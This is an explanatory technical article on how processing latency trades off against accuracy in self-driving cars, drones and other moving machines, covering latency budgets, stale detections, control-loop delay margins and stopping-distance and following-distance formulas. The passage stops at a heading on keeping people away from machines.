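# Latency and accuracy in AI that controls moving machines: when a late decision is safer than a wrong one

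## How a machine gets from sensing to moving

Self-driving cars, drones and automated excavators run on software that turns sensor readings into movement. This takes time, and the world keeps changing while the software computes. A car at 44 mph covers about 20 metres each second. If its computer spends an extra second on a camera image, it may well identify a dark shape in the road more accurately, but the result will describe the view from 20 metres back. If the shape was a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car will already have reached them.

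A machine that decides faster has less time to compute and gather evidence, so it makes more mistakes. For example, a car that brakes hard for a shadow risks a rear-end collision. Engineers have to limit how long the machine may compute and decide what it does if it reaches that limit without an answer. Whether a late decision is safer than a wrong one depends on the machine, its speed and what it can do in the meantime. Delay builds up along the path from sensor to motor, so this section starts there.

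### One camera frame, step by step

The process begins when the camera's shutter opens. The sensor collects light for a few milliseconds, reads the image out and sends it to the computer, which resizes and cleans it. In detection, a neural network turns the pixels into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a confidence score. Tracking links each object to the same object in earlier frames to estimate its speed, which can't be measured from a single still image. Prediction extends every track a few seconds into the future, planning picks a path and a speed that avoid the predicted positions, and control converts the plan into a steering angle and a braking force. Finally, in actuation, motors and hydraulics move the mechanical parts, which is slow compared with computing.

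A latency budget divides the total delay a machine can tolerate among the steps from sensing to moving. InfoQ's *Optimization in Automated Driving* gives an illustrative budget for a 100-millisecond (ms) cycle: 10 ms to acquire the data, 15 to prepare it, 30 to run the detection network, 10 to merge sensor data and track objects, 20 to predict and plan, 5 to run a safety check and 10 to send the commands.

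Real vehicles can be much slower. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) timed a full-size autonomous vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It took a mean of 522 ms to get from sensor data to a driving decision, not counting the time taken by camera exposure and the brakes. Perception (detection and tracking) took 281 ms and planning took 119 ms. Most of the total, 369 ms, was spent packing data into messages, copying it between programs and unpacking it. These transfers took 112 ms of the planning time. In the miniature vehicle described in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), the neural network took only 2.5 ms of the median 59.5 ms between camera capture and motor signal.

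The sources of delay differ between vehicles. For *Driving Scenario Perception-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues logged more than 2,000 miles with test cars from the self-driving company Pony.ai. Perception accounted for 74% of the computing delay in those cars, mostly from processing data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A faster neural network may therefore cut the delay a lot or hardly at all, and engineers have to measure the delay in their own vehicle to find out.

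Mistakes enter at every step and affect the steps that follow. Glare or blur spoils the image. The detector misses an object or reports one that isn't there. If the tracker swaps two cyclists, both get the wrong speed, and the prediction is wrong even though the detection was perfect. Timing adds another error when the computer merges data from several sensors. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that LiDAR and camera results need not describe the same instant. If the vehicle is moving at 44 mph, a gap of 50 ms makes a parked car appear in two places about a metre apart.

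Newer designs replace many of these steps with a single neural network that goes from sensor data to a planned path. In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) describe a production car computer from Sony Honda Mobility that runs both designs at once. In normal operation, the car follows the path from the more direct network, while the step-by-step chain checks that path against the route and the traffic rules. Exposure, data transfer and braking add delay under either design.

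### Latency, jitter and throughput

Latency is the time between an event and the system's response, or the time taken by a named part of that process. End-to-end latency is the time from the sensor reading to a usable plan or command. Some published figures cover the time up to the plan and others the time up to the motor, so two figures with the same name may not be comparable.

Throughput, the number of results per second, is different from latency. The Sony Honda computer's camera delivers a frame every 33 ms and its software works in 100 ms cycles, yet Saito and colleagues measured a mean of 296 ms from shutter to planner output. While the planner works on data from one moment, perception is already processing data from a later one, so a new plan can come out ten times a second and still be based on an image almost 300 ms old. By then the camera has taken eight or nine more frames, and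 a car at 44 mph has moved nearly six metres. A faster camera would shorten only the wait for the next frame, and it can increase latency if the computer can't keep up, because unprocessed frames build up in a queue.

Latency also varies from run to run, which engineers call jitter. The slow runs do the most harm, so a report of mean latency should also give the tail latency, a high percentile such as the 95th or 99th. On He and Shi's vehicle, the mean was 522 ms, the 95th percentile was 789 ms, the 99th was 1,037 ms and the slowest run took 1,418 ms. At 44 mph, a vehicle travels about 10 metres during an average run and more than 20 during a 99th-percentile one. At ten runs a second, a run at least that slow happens every ten seconds on average.

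The running time of some detectors depends on the scene, because they first propose regions of the image that might hold an object and then examine each one. Liu, Dong and colleagues traced much of the variation in running time to this design in *Prophet*. They also ran four perception tasks on one computer. Each task mostly finished within 200 ms, but the step that merges the results had to wait for the slowest task. The gap between merged results was usually above 250 ms and at worst above 800 ms.

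Zhao and colleagues found that close, densely packed obstacles slowed perception the most, and delay is likely to be most dangerous in those conditions. Several times their cars had to brake hard because the LiDAR results came late. Timings from quiet conditions may therefore be misleading. The standard deviation on the Sony Honda computer was only 15 ms, but Saito and colleagues took their measurements in stationary, predefined scenarios and expect more variation in busy scenes.

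### What a late result is worth

A deadline is the latest moment at which an output is still fit for its purpose. Engineers sort deadlines by what a late result is worth, and *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2025) defines three types. After a soft deadline, the result keeps some value, which falls with time. After a firm deadline, the result is worthless, but the delay is not catastrophic. After a hard deadline, the result is worthless and the delay has catastrophic consequences, with damage that grows over time.

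An automated excavator choosing where to dig next has a soft deadline. If the choice comes two seconds late, the machine stands idle for two seconds and then digs in the right place. A drone that maps a field from the air has a firm deadline for each position label on its live map, because the software can discard a late label once a newer one is ready. Brake-by-wire, in which electronics carry the driver's pedal signal to the brakes, has a hard deadline.

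Even in a control system, one missed deadline need not be a disaster. Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, describe a simple case in which the program that computes the next command runs late, so the actuator repeats the previous command, which is still in the buffer. A single repeat may change almost nothing, but too many in a row can make the machine uncontrollable. How many repeats it takes depends on the machine's physics, so engineers can't determine the number from the software alone.

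Industry practice is consistent with this. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Industry Practice in Real-time Systems*, Akesson, Nasri and colleagues surveyed 120 practitioners in 2019 and 2020, mostly from the car, aircraft and consumer electronics industries. Only 15% of those who answered said that the most time-critical functions in their system must never miss a deadline, and 45% said those functions could miss some. Another 35% did not know, which is a little worrying because three quarters of the systems had safety-critical parts.

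### Loops inside loops

Most of these machines run several control loops at once, one inside another. PX4 is an open-source autopilot, and its *Controller Diagrams* describes the arrangement for multi-rotor drones. The outermost controller compares the drone's position with its target and outputs a velocity. The next one converts the error in velocity into an acceleration, which gives a thrust and a tilt. The attitude controller converts the error in tilt into a rotation rate, and the innermost controller uses the error in that rate to set how hard each motor must push. Each loop needs the one inside it to respond faster than it does. In PX4, most motion sensor drivers take 1,000 samples a second and publish data 250 times a second, or every 4 ms. The navigator runs considerably slower.

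Cars have similar layers. InfoQ puts high-level planning at roughly 10 to 20 runs a second and low-level control at 50 to 100. Above both sit choices that can take seconds, such as which road to follow, or what a distant human adviser recommends. The same delay means something quite different in each layer:

| Loop | Usual timescale | Effect of an extra 300 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Motor and attitude control | Milliseconds | A small drone is likely to tumble out of the air |
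| Obstacle avoidance | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | A car at 44 mph travels another 6 metres before it reacts |
| Route choice and remote advice | Seconds | Usually none, if the machine has a safe way to carry on or wait |

Driving tests show that the middle layer can fail sharply as delay increases. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) added delay to several driving networks. With delays of up to 100 ms, the networks completed at least 91% of routes. At 200 ms, they completed at most 8%, and collision rates reached 83% or more. *SWIFT* (2026) ran a similar test in a driving simulator and found a more gradual decline: a modest loss at 100 ms, a large one at 500 ms, and a success rate below 1% at 1,000 ms. The 1,000 ms result overstates the effect of delay alone, because each new decision waited until the previous one took effect, so the car also received only one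 command a second.

A production car can work with plans that are 296 ms old, probably partly because the delay falls in the planning loop rather than the control loop. *SWIFT* delayed the control command itself, whereas the Sony Honda planner outputs a path covering the next five seconds, which a separate motion controller follows. Such a path goes out of date more slowly than a brake command, at least until something unexpected enters it.

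### False activations, missed detections and the safe state

A decision can be wrong in two ways. A false activation is a protective action, such as hard braking, taken when no hazard is present. A missed detection is a failure to report a real hazard in time to act. A detector that correctly identifies a pedestrian after the last moment to brake has therefore missed that pedestrian, even if it scores highly on a test set of still images.

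Engineers can adjust the confidence score at which the machine reacts. A lower threshold catches more real hazards but also causes more false alarms, such as reacting to shadows. A single accuracy figure shows neither this tradeoff nor how often the machine has to decide. Suppose a detector reports a nonexistent obstacle in one frame out of 10,000. At ten frames a second, a car that braked for every such frame would brake for nothing three or four times an hour. Checking several frames before braking removes many of these errors but takes time.

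When a machine has no reliable decision to act on, it needs to enter a safe state, a condition in which it poses acceptably low risk without further decisions. For a car, this often means standing still, preferably out of traffic. A drone can't switch off in mid-air, and some heavy machines can't stop safely at every point in their work. In the survey by Akesson and colleagues, 40% of respondents said their system switches to a degraded or safe mode when a task misses its deadline, while 45% said it reports the problem and carries on (some systems do both).

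Yano and Azumi argue that driving software needs such a fallback because running times vary too much with the scene and the hardware to rule out a rare missed deadline. In the Autoware set-up they describe, a second computer holds copies of parts of the localization, planning and control software. If the main system fails, the copies can bring the car to an emergency stop using dead reckoning, an estimate of position from the car's own motion. Something still has to trigger the stop, and like a detector, the trigger can fire too late for the car to stop safely or so early that the car abandons a plan that would have arrived in time.

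## How delay turns a correct answer into a wrong one

A detector can find every object in an image and still give the machine wrong information, because the scene may have changed since the image was taken. Its answer becomes a stale output once the observations behind it no longer match the world. The harm depends mostly on how fast and how predictably things move.

### How far things move during the delay

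The position error is roughly the latency multiplied by the relative speed of the machine and the object. A car approaching a parked van at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) with 100 ms of latency places the van two metres too far away.

| Situation | Relative speed | Error after 100 ms | Error after 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks across the road | 1.4 m/s, sideways | 0.14 m | 0.42 m |
| Drone flies towards a tree | 15 m/s | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
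| Car approaches a parked van | 20 m/s | 2 m | 6 m |
| Two cars approach each other, each at 20 m/s | 40 m/s | 4 m | 12 m |

A car that follows another at the same speed makes almost no error of this kind, even with a long delay, until the car in front brakes. Turning adds an error in direction equal to the turning rate times the latency. A drone that turns at 90 degrees a second with 100 ms of latency has a direction error of 9 degrees, so it places a tree 20 metres away about three metres to the side of its true position.

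The machine can correct part of this error. Its motion sensors measure roughly how far it has moved and turned since the shutter opened, so it can shift the old picture to match. That removes most of the error for the van and the tree, but not the part caused by the pedestrian's steps or the oncoming car's own speed.

The machine has to predict where moving objects will be. The simplest method assumes that each object keeps its speed and direction. If the object accelerates or brakes at a rate *a* during a latency *L*, the prediction is off by about ½*aL*². For a car that brakes at 8 m/s², the error is 0.36 metres after 300 ms but 4 metres after one second. Prediction therefore works well for smooth motion over short delays.

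Extrapolating motion to compensate for delay can also increase the error. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s stops at the kerb just after the camera takes its image. After 300 ms, the predicted position is wrong by 0.42 metres, while the old position is still correct. The method has nothing to extrapolate for a child who has not yet come out from behind a van.

### Scoring a detector against the present

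Standard detector tests compare the output with the input image, however long the detector took. In *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), Li, Wang and Ramanan proposed comparing it with the world at the moment the detector answers. Their benchmark plays street video at 30 frames a second and, at every frame, compares the latest object positions the detector has finished computing with the true positions in that frame. A detector that needs 700 ms returns positions that are already 700 ms old, and the benchmark keeps using them for another 700 ms until the next set is ready.

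The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds more of the objects, reports fewer that don't exist and places its boxes more tightly. A highly accurate detector that took 700 ms to run scored 38.0 in the standard test but 6.2 in the streaming one. A fast detector, which took 31 ms on heavily shrunken images, scored 6.0 overall in the streaming test and zero on small objects. The best single detector took 57 ms at half the original resolution and scored 12.0.

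Li and colleagues also found that a detector can sometimes give more up-to-date results by waiting for a new frame. The 57 ms detector, for example, gets a new frame every 33 ms, so when it finishes its first frame, the newest one available is already 24 ms old. If it starts on that frame at once, its next result will describe an image 80 ms old. If it waits 10 ms for a new frame, the result arrives 10 ms later but describes an image only 57 ms old. This scheduling rule raised the score from 12.0 to 13.0.

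A year later, *Pylot* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2021), which describes an open-source driving system, applied the same idea to the modules of a self-driving car. Its "timely accuracy" compares a module's output with the truth at the moment the module finishes. If the input dates from time *t* and the module runs for *r* seconds, it compares the output with the state of the world at *t* + *r*. This measure is slightly less strict than the streaming score, which also counts the time an old output stays in use.

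To isolate the effect of delay, Gog and colleagues delayed the answers of a perfect pedestrian detector, which read the true positions from a driving simulator. With the car moving at 20 m/s, a delay of 35 ms halved the score. With the delay fixed at 20 ms, the median score fell from perfect at 10 m/s to zero at 40 m/s, although a car at 40 m/s moves only 0.8 metres in that time.

The drop is so steep partly because the score counts a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. A box the same size as the true one fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width, or about 17 centimetres for a pedestrian half a metre wide. A car would still brake if its detection were off by 20 centimetres, so these scores show how quickly detections become outdated but are a poor guide to how many people the car would hit.

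Li and colleagues timed their detectors on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, and the same networks would run much faster today. But developers have used some of the extra speed for larger models, and *SWIFT* lists recent driving models that take 340 to 790 ms per decision. In wide-area drone video, a single very high-resolution frame can take seconds to process, so *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) extends streaming scores to object tracking in such video.

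Event cameras, a newer type of sensor, don't remove the problem either. Each pixel reports changes in brightness as they happen instead of waiting for a full frame. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) note that the sensor reacts within microseconds, but the detectors that process its output still take tens of milliseconds. On driving recordings, bounding boxes that started with a perfect score of 100 scored only 73 after 33 ms.

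### How much prediction recovers

Li and colleagues added a forecasting step that estimated each object's speed from its earlier boxes and moved the box forward. This raised their best score from 13.0 to 16.7. Because forecasting covered part of the delay, a slower and more accurate detector setting, at 93 ms, became the best, scoring 17.8. Good prediction can therefore make longer computation worthwhile. Still, even in a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, the score reached only 20.3, about half of what the most accurate detector scored in the standard test.

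Sen and colleagues built prediction into the detector itself by training it to predict, from past observations, where objects would be 33 ms later. They also gave it features from the previous step so it could detect motion. The added parts increased processing time by less than a millisecond. The detector recovered 71% of the accuracy lost to delay in driving scenes and 91% in recordings of fast-moving drones, so prediction can still work when objects move fast.

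Birds and insects were much harder. The predicting detector scored 21 out of 100 on them, while the best conventional one scored 2. Their abrupt changes of direction probably explain part of the low score, but they are also very small in the image, which makes them hard to detect even without a delay.

### When the faster, less accurate answer wins

Gog and colleagues also compared real pedestrian detectors that differed in speed and accuracy. At high driving speeds, fast detectors with low accuracy on still images had better timely accuracy than slow detectors with high accuracy on still images. No single detector was best at every driving speed. If a car's detector is chosen for its accuracy on still images, it may therefore be the wrong one for a fast road.

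Gog and colleagues found a similar pattern in planning. In their simulated scenario, a person steps out from behind a truck into the car's lane, 20 metres ahead, and the car must swerve. The planners received perfect information about the scene, so only planning could fail. The team ran each of three planning methods in a coarse, fast setting and a fine, slow one, at speeds from 16 to 22 m/s. The settings with low running times did better. One slow setting had a 99th-percentile running time of 760 ms, in which a car at 20 m/s covers about 15 of the 20 metres. Faster planning had a drawback, however, as one method avoided the collision in more cases than another but gave a rougher ride.

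The value of extra computation is also limited for reasons other than delay. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high resolution, passed both results to the same braking controller or path planner, and compared the decisions. They ignored staleness, so the high-resolution result was not penalized for being slower. In one set of 3,376 street images, the higher resolution made the braking decision better or worse in only 273. Across the datasets and controllers, 34% to 62% of such changes were for the worse.

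In one of these images, the high-resolution mode found a bus that the low-resolution mode had missed. The software then wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard unnecessarily. Cong and Luong scored single decisions rather than whole drives, so their percentages don't translate into crash rates. Their results still show that a detector's extra accuracy may not be worth any delay, and that engineers need to check how that accuracy affects what the car does.

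### Why late corrections can make a machine unstable

In a feedback loop, where the machine keeps measuring its error and correcting it, one late correction can cause the next error. Suppose a car drifts to the right of its lane and the controller steers left. When the car gets back to the centre, the controller is still using a measurement that shows the car on the right, so it keeps steering left. The car overshoots, and the controller then steers too far back to the right for the same reason. If the delay is short, each swing is smaller than the last. If the delay is long enough, the swings grow, even though every measurement was correct when it was taken.

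Engineers can calculate a loop's delay margin, which is how much extra delay it can tolerate. When an error swings back and forth, the loop usually corrects slow swings strongly and fast ones weakly. At the crossover frequency, the correction is exactly as large as the error. If that correction also comes half a cycle late, it pushes the machine further in the direction it is already going, and the swing never dies out. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can take at the crossover frequency before this happens.

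A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians to a swing with frequency ω. The loop reaches its limit when this lag uses up the phase margin, which gives the formula in the course notes *Delay and delay margin*:

delay margin = phase margin (in radians) ÷ crossover frequency (in radians per second)

A control loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 rad/s, about 1.6 cycles per second, tolerates another 105 ms of delay. With the same phase margin and a crossover frequency of 60 rad/s, it tolerates only about 17 ms. The PX4 autopilot publishes motion data every 4 ms, and waiting that long for a reading would use up almost a quarter of the 17 ms.

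*Predictor-Based Time Delay Control of A Hex-Jet Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2025) explains that small, agile aircraft are more sensitive to delay because they need a high crossover frequency to correct their tilt quickly. Stronger corrections make any machine more sensitive to delay. In an example from the course notes, making the controller respond ten times as strongly cuts the delay margin from 3.49 seconds to 0.30. *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (2025) found that, in simulated vehicles, delay did more harm when controllers were tuned to reach the path sooner, even at 1 m/s.

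Engineers can often make a controller tolerate more delay by making it gentler, but the machine then recovers more slowly from a gust or a bump. If the machine falls over without constant correction, gentler control can add only a limited amount of tolerance. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that the delay a linear controller can tolerate on such a machine, called its delay margin, has an upper limit if the controller's rules stay fixed over time. For example, if a small tilt grows by a factor of 2.7 every 100 ms, no such controller can tolerate more than 200 ms of delay. Controllers that come close to this limit are impractical, so the usable limit is lower.

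Leaving delay out of the model gives engineers false confidence. *Analysis of the Effect of Time Delay for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022) compared a drone's behaviour with two models of it. The model without delay predicted that the controller could respond about 3.1 times as strongly before the drone became unstable. In the experiment, the factor was 1.4, as the model with delay had predicted.

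Prediction also helps here, and it is easier because the machine's own commands and much of its physics are known. In *Drifting in the Future*, a 2026 study of cars that deliberately slide around corners, delays in steering and engine response caused growing swings on a circle of 10 metres radius. Giving the controller a prediction of the car's future state removed the instability in simulation and in a real car.

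### A driving test with added delay

The formula covers simple loops with a constant delay. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (May 2026), Weng and Yun added delay to a simulated car driven by a neural network, which turns a single camera's image and the car's speed directly into driving commands. They tested each setting in 12 runs, covering two routes in each of two simulated towns with no, light and heavier traffic. To imitate slow computation, they kept the previous command in force for a fixed time before applying the new one.

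They also varied the size of the image, which shows the benefit of accepting a longer delay to process more detail. With images at three-quarters of full size and a 50 ms delay, the car ran 42 red lights in 12 runs. With full-size images and a 100 ms delay, it ran only 14, because traffic lights are small and the extra detail helps. But it also strayed across lane lines more often, about 10 times per route instead of 7.

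A third setup used the small images on open road and switched to full size within 5 metres of a traffic light. It ran 15 red lights, had no collisions and crossed the lines less often than either fixed setting. The simulator supplied the positions of the lights, which a real car could get from a map. Full-size images justified the extra delay only at junctions, where small details matter.

With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed nearly all its routes and collided in 0 to 25% of runs, depending on the version of the network and the image size. From 150 ms, collisions rose sharply and completion began to fall. At 200 ms, the car completed at most 8% of its routes. Each setting had only 12 runs, so a single run shifts the result by about 8 percentage points. This makes the exact delay at which performance drops uncertain, but the collapse by 200 ms is far too large to be chance.

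In one setting at 150 ms, the car still finished 11 of 12 routes, but it collided in about 7 of the 12 runs (58%) and crossed lane lines about 67 times per route. This suggests that the failure may begin with late corrections that make the car weave from side to side, although Weng and Yun did not measure the weaving.

These results don't establish 150 ms as a general limit for self-driving cars, because Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands along with the delay at settings of 100 ms and above. At the 150 ms setting, each command took effect 150 ms after its image and stayed in force for another 150 ms, so the car was acting on images 150 to 300 ms old. A car with the same delay but a new command every 50 ms would probably have done better.

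The effect of delay also depends on the controller. Performance fell more gradually in the *SWIFT* test, which used a different network, different routes and a planner that outputs a path. The car completed 372 of 660 runs with no added delay and 110 at 500 ms. By contrast, a simulated drone in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) could follow a circle with 60 ms of control delay but became unstable at 70 ms. That limit, too, applies only to the controller, flight path and definition of failure used in the test.

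The delay a car can tolerate depends on its speed, even when the car and its controller stay the same. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) models a car whose steering responds 200 ms late, roughly like a human driver's. With realistic settings, such a car usually has a critical speed below which it returns to a straight path after a small disturbance. Above that speed it may not, so a delay that is harmless at town speeds can be dangerous on a motorway.

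Tests that pause the simulation while the software computes can't reveal any of these thresholds. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* that Bench2Drive, the simulation benchmark *SWIFT* used, does this by default. *SWIFT* had to add the delay itself. Without that extra test, its car would have earned the same driving score whether it took a tenth of a second or a full second to decide.

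## Setting a latency budget from speed, distance and braking

Before testing a machine, engineers can estimate how much delay it can tolerate. They need to know its speed, the distance to whatever it might hit, and how hard it can brake or swerve.

### Stopping within the clear road

Suppose a car must always be able to stop within a clear distance *d*, the stretch of road ahead that its sensors show to be empty. At speed *v* and with deceleration *a*, it needs *v*²/2*a* metres to brake. The distance left over is what the car can cover before the brakes take hold, so the delay it can afford is:

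t = (d − v²/2a) ÷ v

The table shows the result for 40 metres of clear road, assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road, which is hard braking, and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Braking distance, dry | Latency budget, dry | Latency budget, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |
| 60 km/h | 20 m | 1.2 s | 0.3 s |
| 70 km/h | 27 m | 0.7 s | Cannot stop in time |
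| 80 km/h | 35 m | 0.2 s | Cannot stop in time |

Slowing down gives the computer more time to decide, for two reasons. The braking distance shrinks with the square of the speed, which leaves more distance to travel before braking must start, and the car takes longer to cover that distance. On a dry road, slowing from 80 to 70 km/h more than triples the latency budget. Above about 85 km/h, the car can't stop within 40 metres even if it reacts instantly, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

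Even a small overrun can cause a collision. If the car travelling at 80 km/h starts braking a tenth of a second too late, it hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h. If it starts half a second too late, it hits at about 45 km/h.

Only part of the latency budget is available to the software. At 70 km/h, the total is about 670 ms. If the brakes need 200 ms to build up force, and the obstacle appears just after a frame so that the car waits another 100 ms for the next processing cycle, about 370 ms is left for sensing, data transfer and computing. The Sony Honda computer, with a mean of 296 ms from shutter to plan, would usually fit within that limit, but the vehicle that He and Shi timed, with a mean of 522 ms, would not. At 80 km/h, the brakes alone would use nearly the whole budget.

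Engineers can also solve the equation for the highest speed that a total delay *T* allows:

v = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT

He and Shi's vehicle has a mean total delay of 822 ms, including 300 ms added for the brakes and the wait. If it can see 40 metres of clear road, this delay limits it to about 67 km/h in dry conditions. Halving the delay would raise the limit only to about 75 km/h, while seeing 60 metres of clear road would raise it to about 86 km/h.

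The clear distance is the least certain number in the calculation. If a child steps out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead, *d* drops at once from 40 metres to 10. A car with a total delay of 0.6 seconds can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 30 km/h or less.

### Response time and safe following distance

When a car follows another one, the obstacle is moving, so the rear car doesn't need enough room to stop from full speed. But the front car may brake suddenly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a formal model that defines how large the gap must be:

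d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² ÷ 2b_min − v_f² ÷ 2b_max

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. The rear car can accelerate at up to *a_max* and must brake at *b_min* or harder, while *b_max* is the hardest the front car can brake. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explains that ρ is the longest time the rear car might take to start braking. The model allows any behaviour during that time, so the formula assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates as hard as it can until the brakes engage.

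This increases the effect of latency on the required gap. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with *a_max* at 3 m/s², *b_min* at 4 m/s² and *b_max* at 8 m/s². A response time of 0.5 seconds requires a gap of 43 metres, and one second requires 63. The extra half-second adds almost 20 metres, although the car would cover only 10 in that time at a steady speed. If the car's design prevented it from accelerating during the delay, a one-second response time would require only 45 metres, which reduces the gap nearly as much as halving the latency.

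Two cars driving towards each other in the same lane both have to brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which checks the model with formal proofs, notes that the safe distance again allows for the worst behaviour throughout the reaction time. With the values above, this distance grows from about 136 metres to 175 when both cars' reaction times increase from half a second to one second.

In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) use the response-time term to decide where a car should do its computing. Their car can send planning work to a roadside or cloud server over a wireless link, which saves energy and onboard computing but lengthens the response time. While the server does the planning, the software keeps checking whether the gap is safe with the longer response time. If it isn't, the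 software checks again with the car's own response time plus the time needed to switch back to onboard planning.

At the speeds in the example, if the response takes 500 ms with the server and 300 ms on board, with 50 ms more for the switch, the car may use the server freely when the gap is above 43 metres. Between 38 and 43 metres, it is in what Dehler and colleagues call the "guarded" state, in which the server keeps planning while the car prepares its own planner to take over. Below 38 metres, the car switches to its own planner and brakes. The onboard planner can run in the background at a reduced rate to make the switch quick, but this uses up some of the energy saved.

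The gap therefore determines how long the car may take to react. But the check is reliable only if the 500 ms assumption holds, and a wireless link that sometimes takes longer needs a larger value.

### How fast a drone can fly towards an obstacle

A drone can often avoid an obstacle by moving sideways instead of stopping. Falanga and colleagues derived a speed limit for this case, which Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, extended and tested on a two-kilogram drone that dodges thrown balls. The original limit is:

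v_max = R ÷ (t_lat + 2√(R_sum/a))

- *v_max* is the highest speed at which the drone can still avoid a stationary obstacle.
- *R* is the distance at which the sensor detects the obstacle.
- *t_lat* is the latency from detection to the command to dodge.
- *R_sum* is the radius of the drone plus that of the obstacle, 0.8 metres in this study.
- *a* is the drone's sideways acceleration.

The square-root term, including its factor of two, is the time the drone needs to move 0.8 metres sideways, speeding up for the first half of the distance and slowing down for the second.

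For a drone with a detection range of 2 metres and an acceleration of 10 m/s², the sideways move takes 0.57 seconds. An ordinary camera with a latency of 26 ms then allows a speed of 3.38 m/s, and an event camera with 7 ms allows 3.49 m/s. Cutting the latency by almost three quarters therefore raises the speed limit by only 3%. Even with no latency, the limit would be 3.54 m/s, whereas doubling the detection range would double the limit.

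This result depends on the latency already being short. By the same formula, a latency of 300 ms would lower the limit to 2.3 m/s. Latency also matters more for agile drones. At an acceleration of 200 m/s², cutting it from 26 to 7 ms would raise the safe speed by 14%. The formula covers only obstacle avoidance, so the inner loops that keep the drone level still need very short delays.

Falanga's limit assumes that the obstacle stands still and that the drone dodges as soon as it detects something. Mandaokar and Rinner added the obstacle's own speed and the decision time, during which the software gathers evidence before it orders a dodge. In their version, the drone must start the dodge before the obstacle comes closer than a critical distance:

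d_crit = R_sum + v_c (t_lat + t_evade)

Here *v_c* is the closing speed, *t_lat* now includes the decision time, and *t_evade* is the time the drone needs to get out of the way. For an obstacle coming straight at the drone, *t_evade* is √(2R_sum/a). Adding *R_sum* ensures that the drone finishes moving aside before the obstacle is within 0.8 metres.

The test drone could accelerate at 15 m/s², so evading took 0.33 seconds. Its small onboard computer, a Raspberry Pi 4B, processed each radar frame in about 14 ms, and the decision took a median of 61 ms in indoor flights. Evading therefore took up about four fifths of the total time. At the highest closing speed in the tests, 14.6 m/s, halving the radar processing time would shorten the distance needed by only 10 centimetres. One more metre of detection range would allow a closing speed about 2.5 m/s higher.

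Mandaokar and Rinner make the same point with an earlier drone that used an event camera. It processed each batch of data in 3.5 ms but started dodging only about 3 metres from the obstacle. The radar drone processed data more slowly, but when hovering outdoors it started dodging when the obstacle was 8.2 to 9.5 metres away on average. Radar also measures an object's approach speed directly, whereas a camera needs several frames to estimate it.

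The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor flights, which used a safety tether, and in all 39 untethered outdoor manoeuvres. It started outside the critical distance in 15 of the 20 indoor flights, in all 24 outdoor manoeuvres from a hover, and in only 8 of the 15 in forward flight. The formula assumes a perfectly aimed ball and ignores the drone's braking, so a drone that starts inside the critical distance may still escape.

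Fifty-nine successes are encouraging but don't rule out a failure rate of a few percent. The indoor flights also used only the largest of three balls, which had triggered the system most reliably. In 390 throws at a stationary drone, the system triggered a dodge only 89% of the time, and 70% of the time with the smallest ball in smoke. In these tests, missed detections were a bigger problem than slow processing.

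Frame rate also mattered. Mandaokar and Rinner replayed 300 recorded throws using only every third radar frame, which reduced the rate from 100 frames a second to 33. The number of throws that triggered a dodge outside the critical distance fell from 283 to 183, because the system reacted later. A few milliseconds of processing per frame may matter little, but a long gap between frames lets the object get closer before the system can react.

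A drone's software design matters more at higher speeds. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) compares the team's neural network with two older methods in simulated flights through forests, streets and other obstacles. All three did about equally well at 3 m/s. At 5 m/s, both older methods failed some runs. The network still succeeded in 70% of runs at 10 m/s. Latency explains only part of the difference. One older method was slow because it had to observe an obstacle several times before adding it to its map. The other was fast, but it was sensitive to sensor noise and could choose from only a few paths.

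### How far to keep people from a machine

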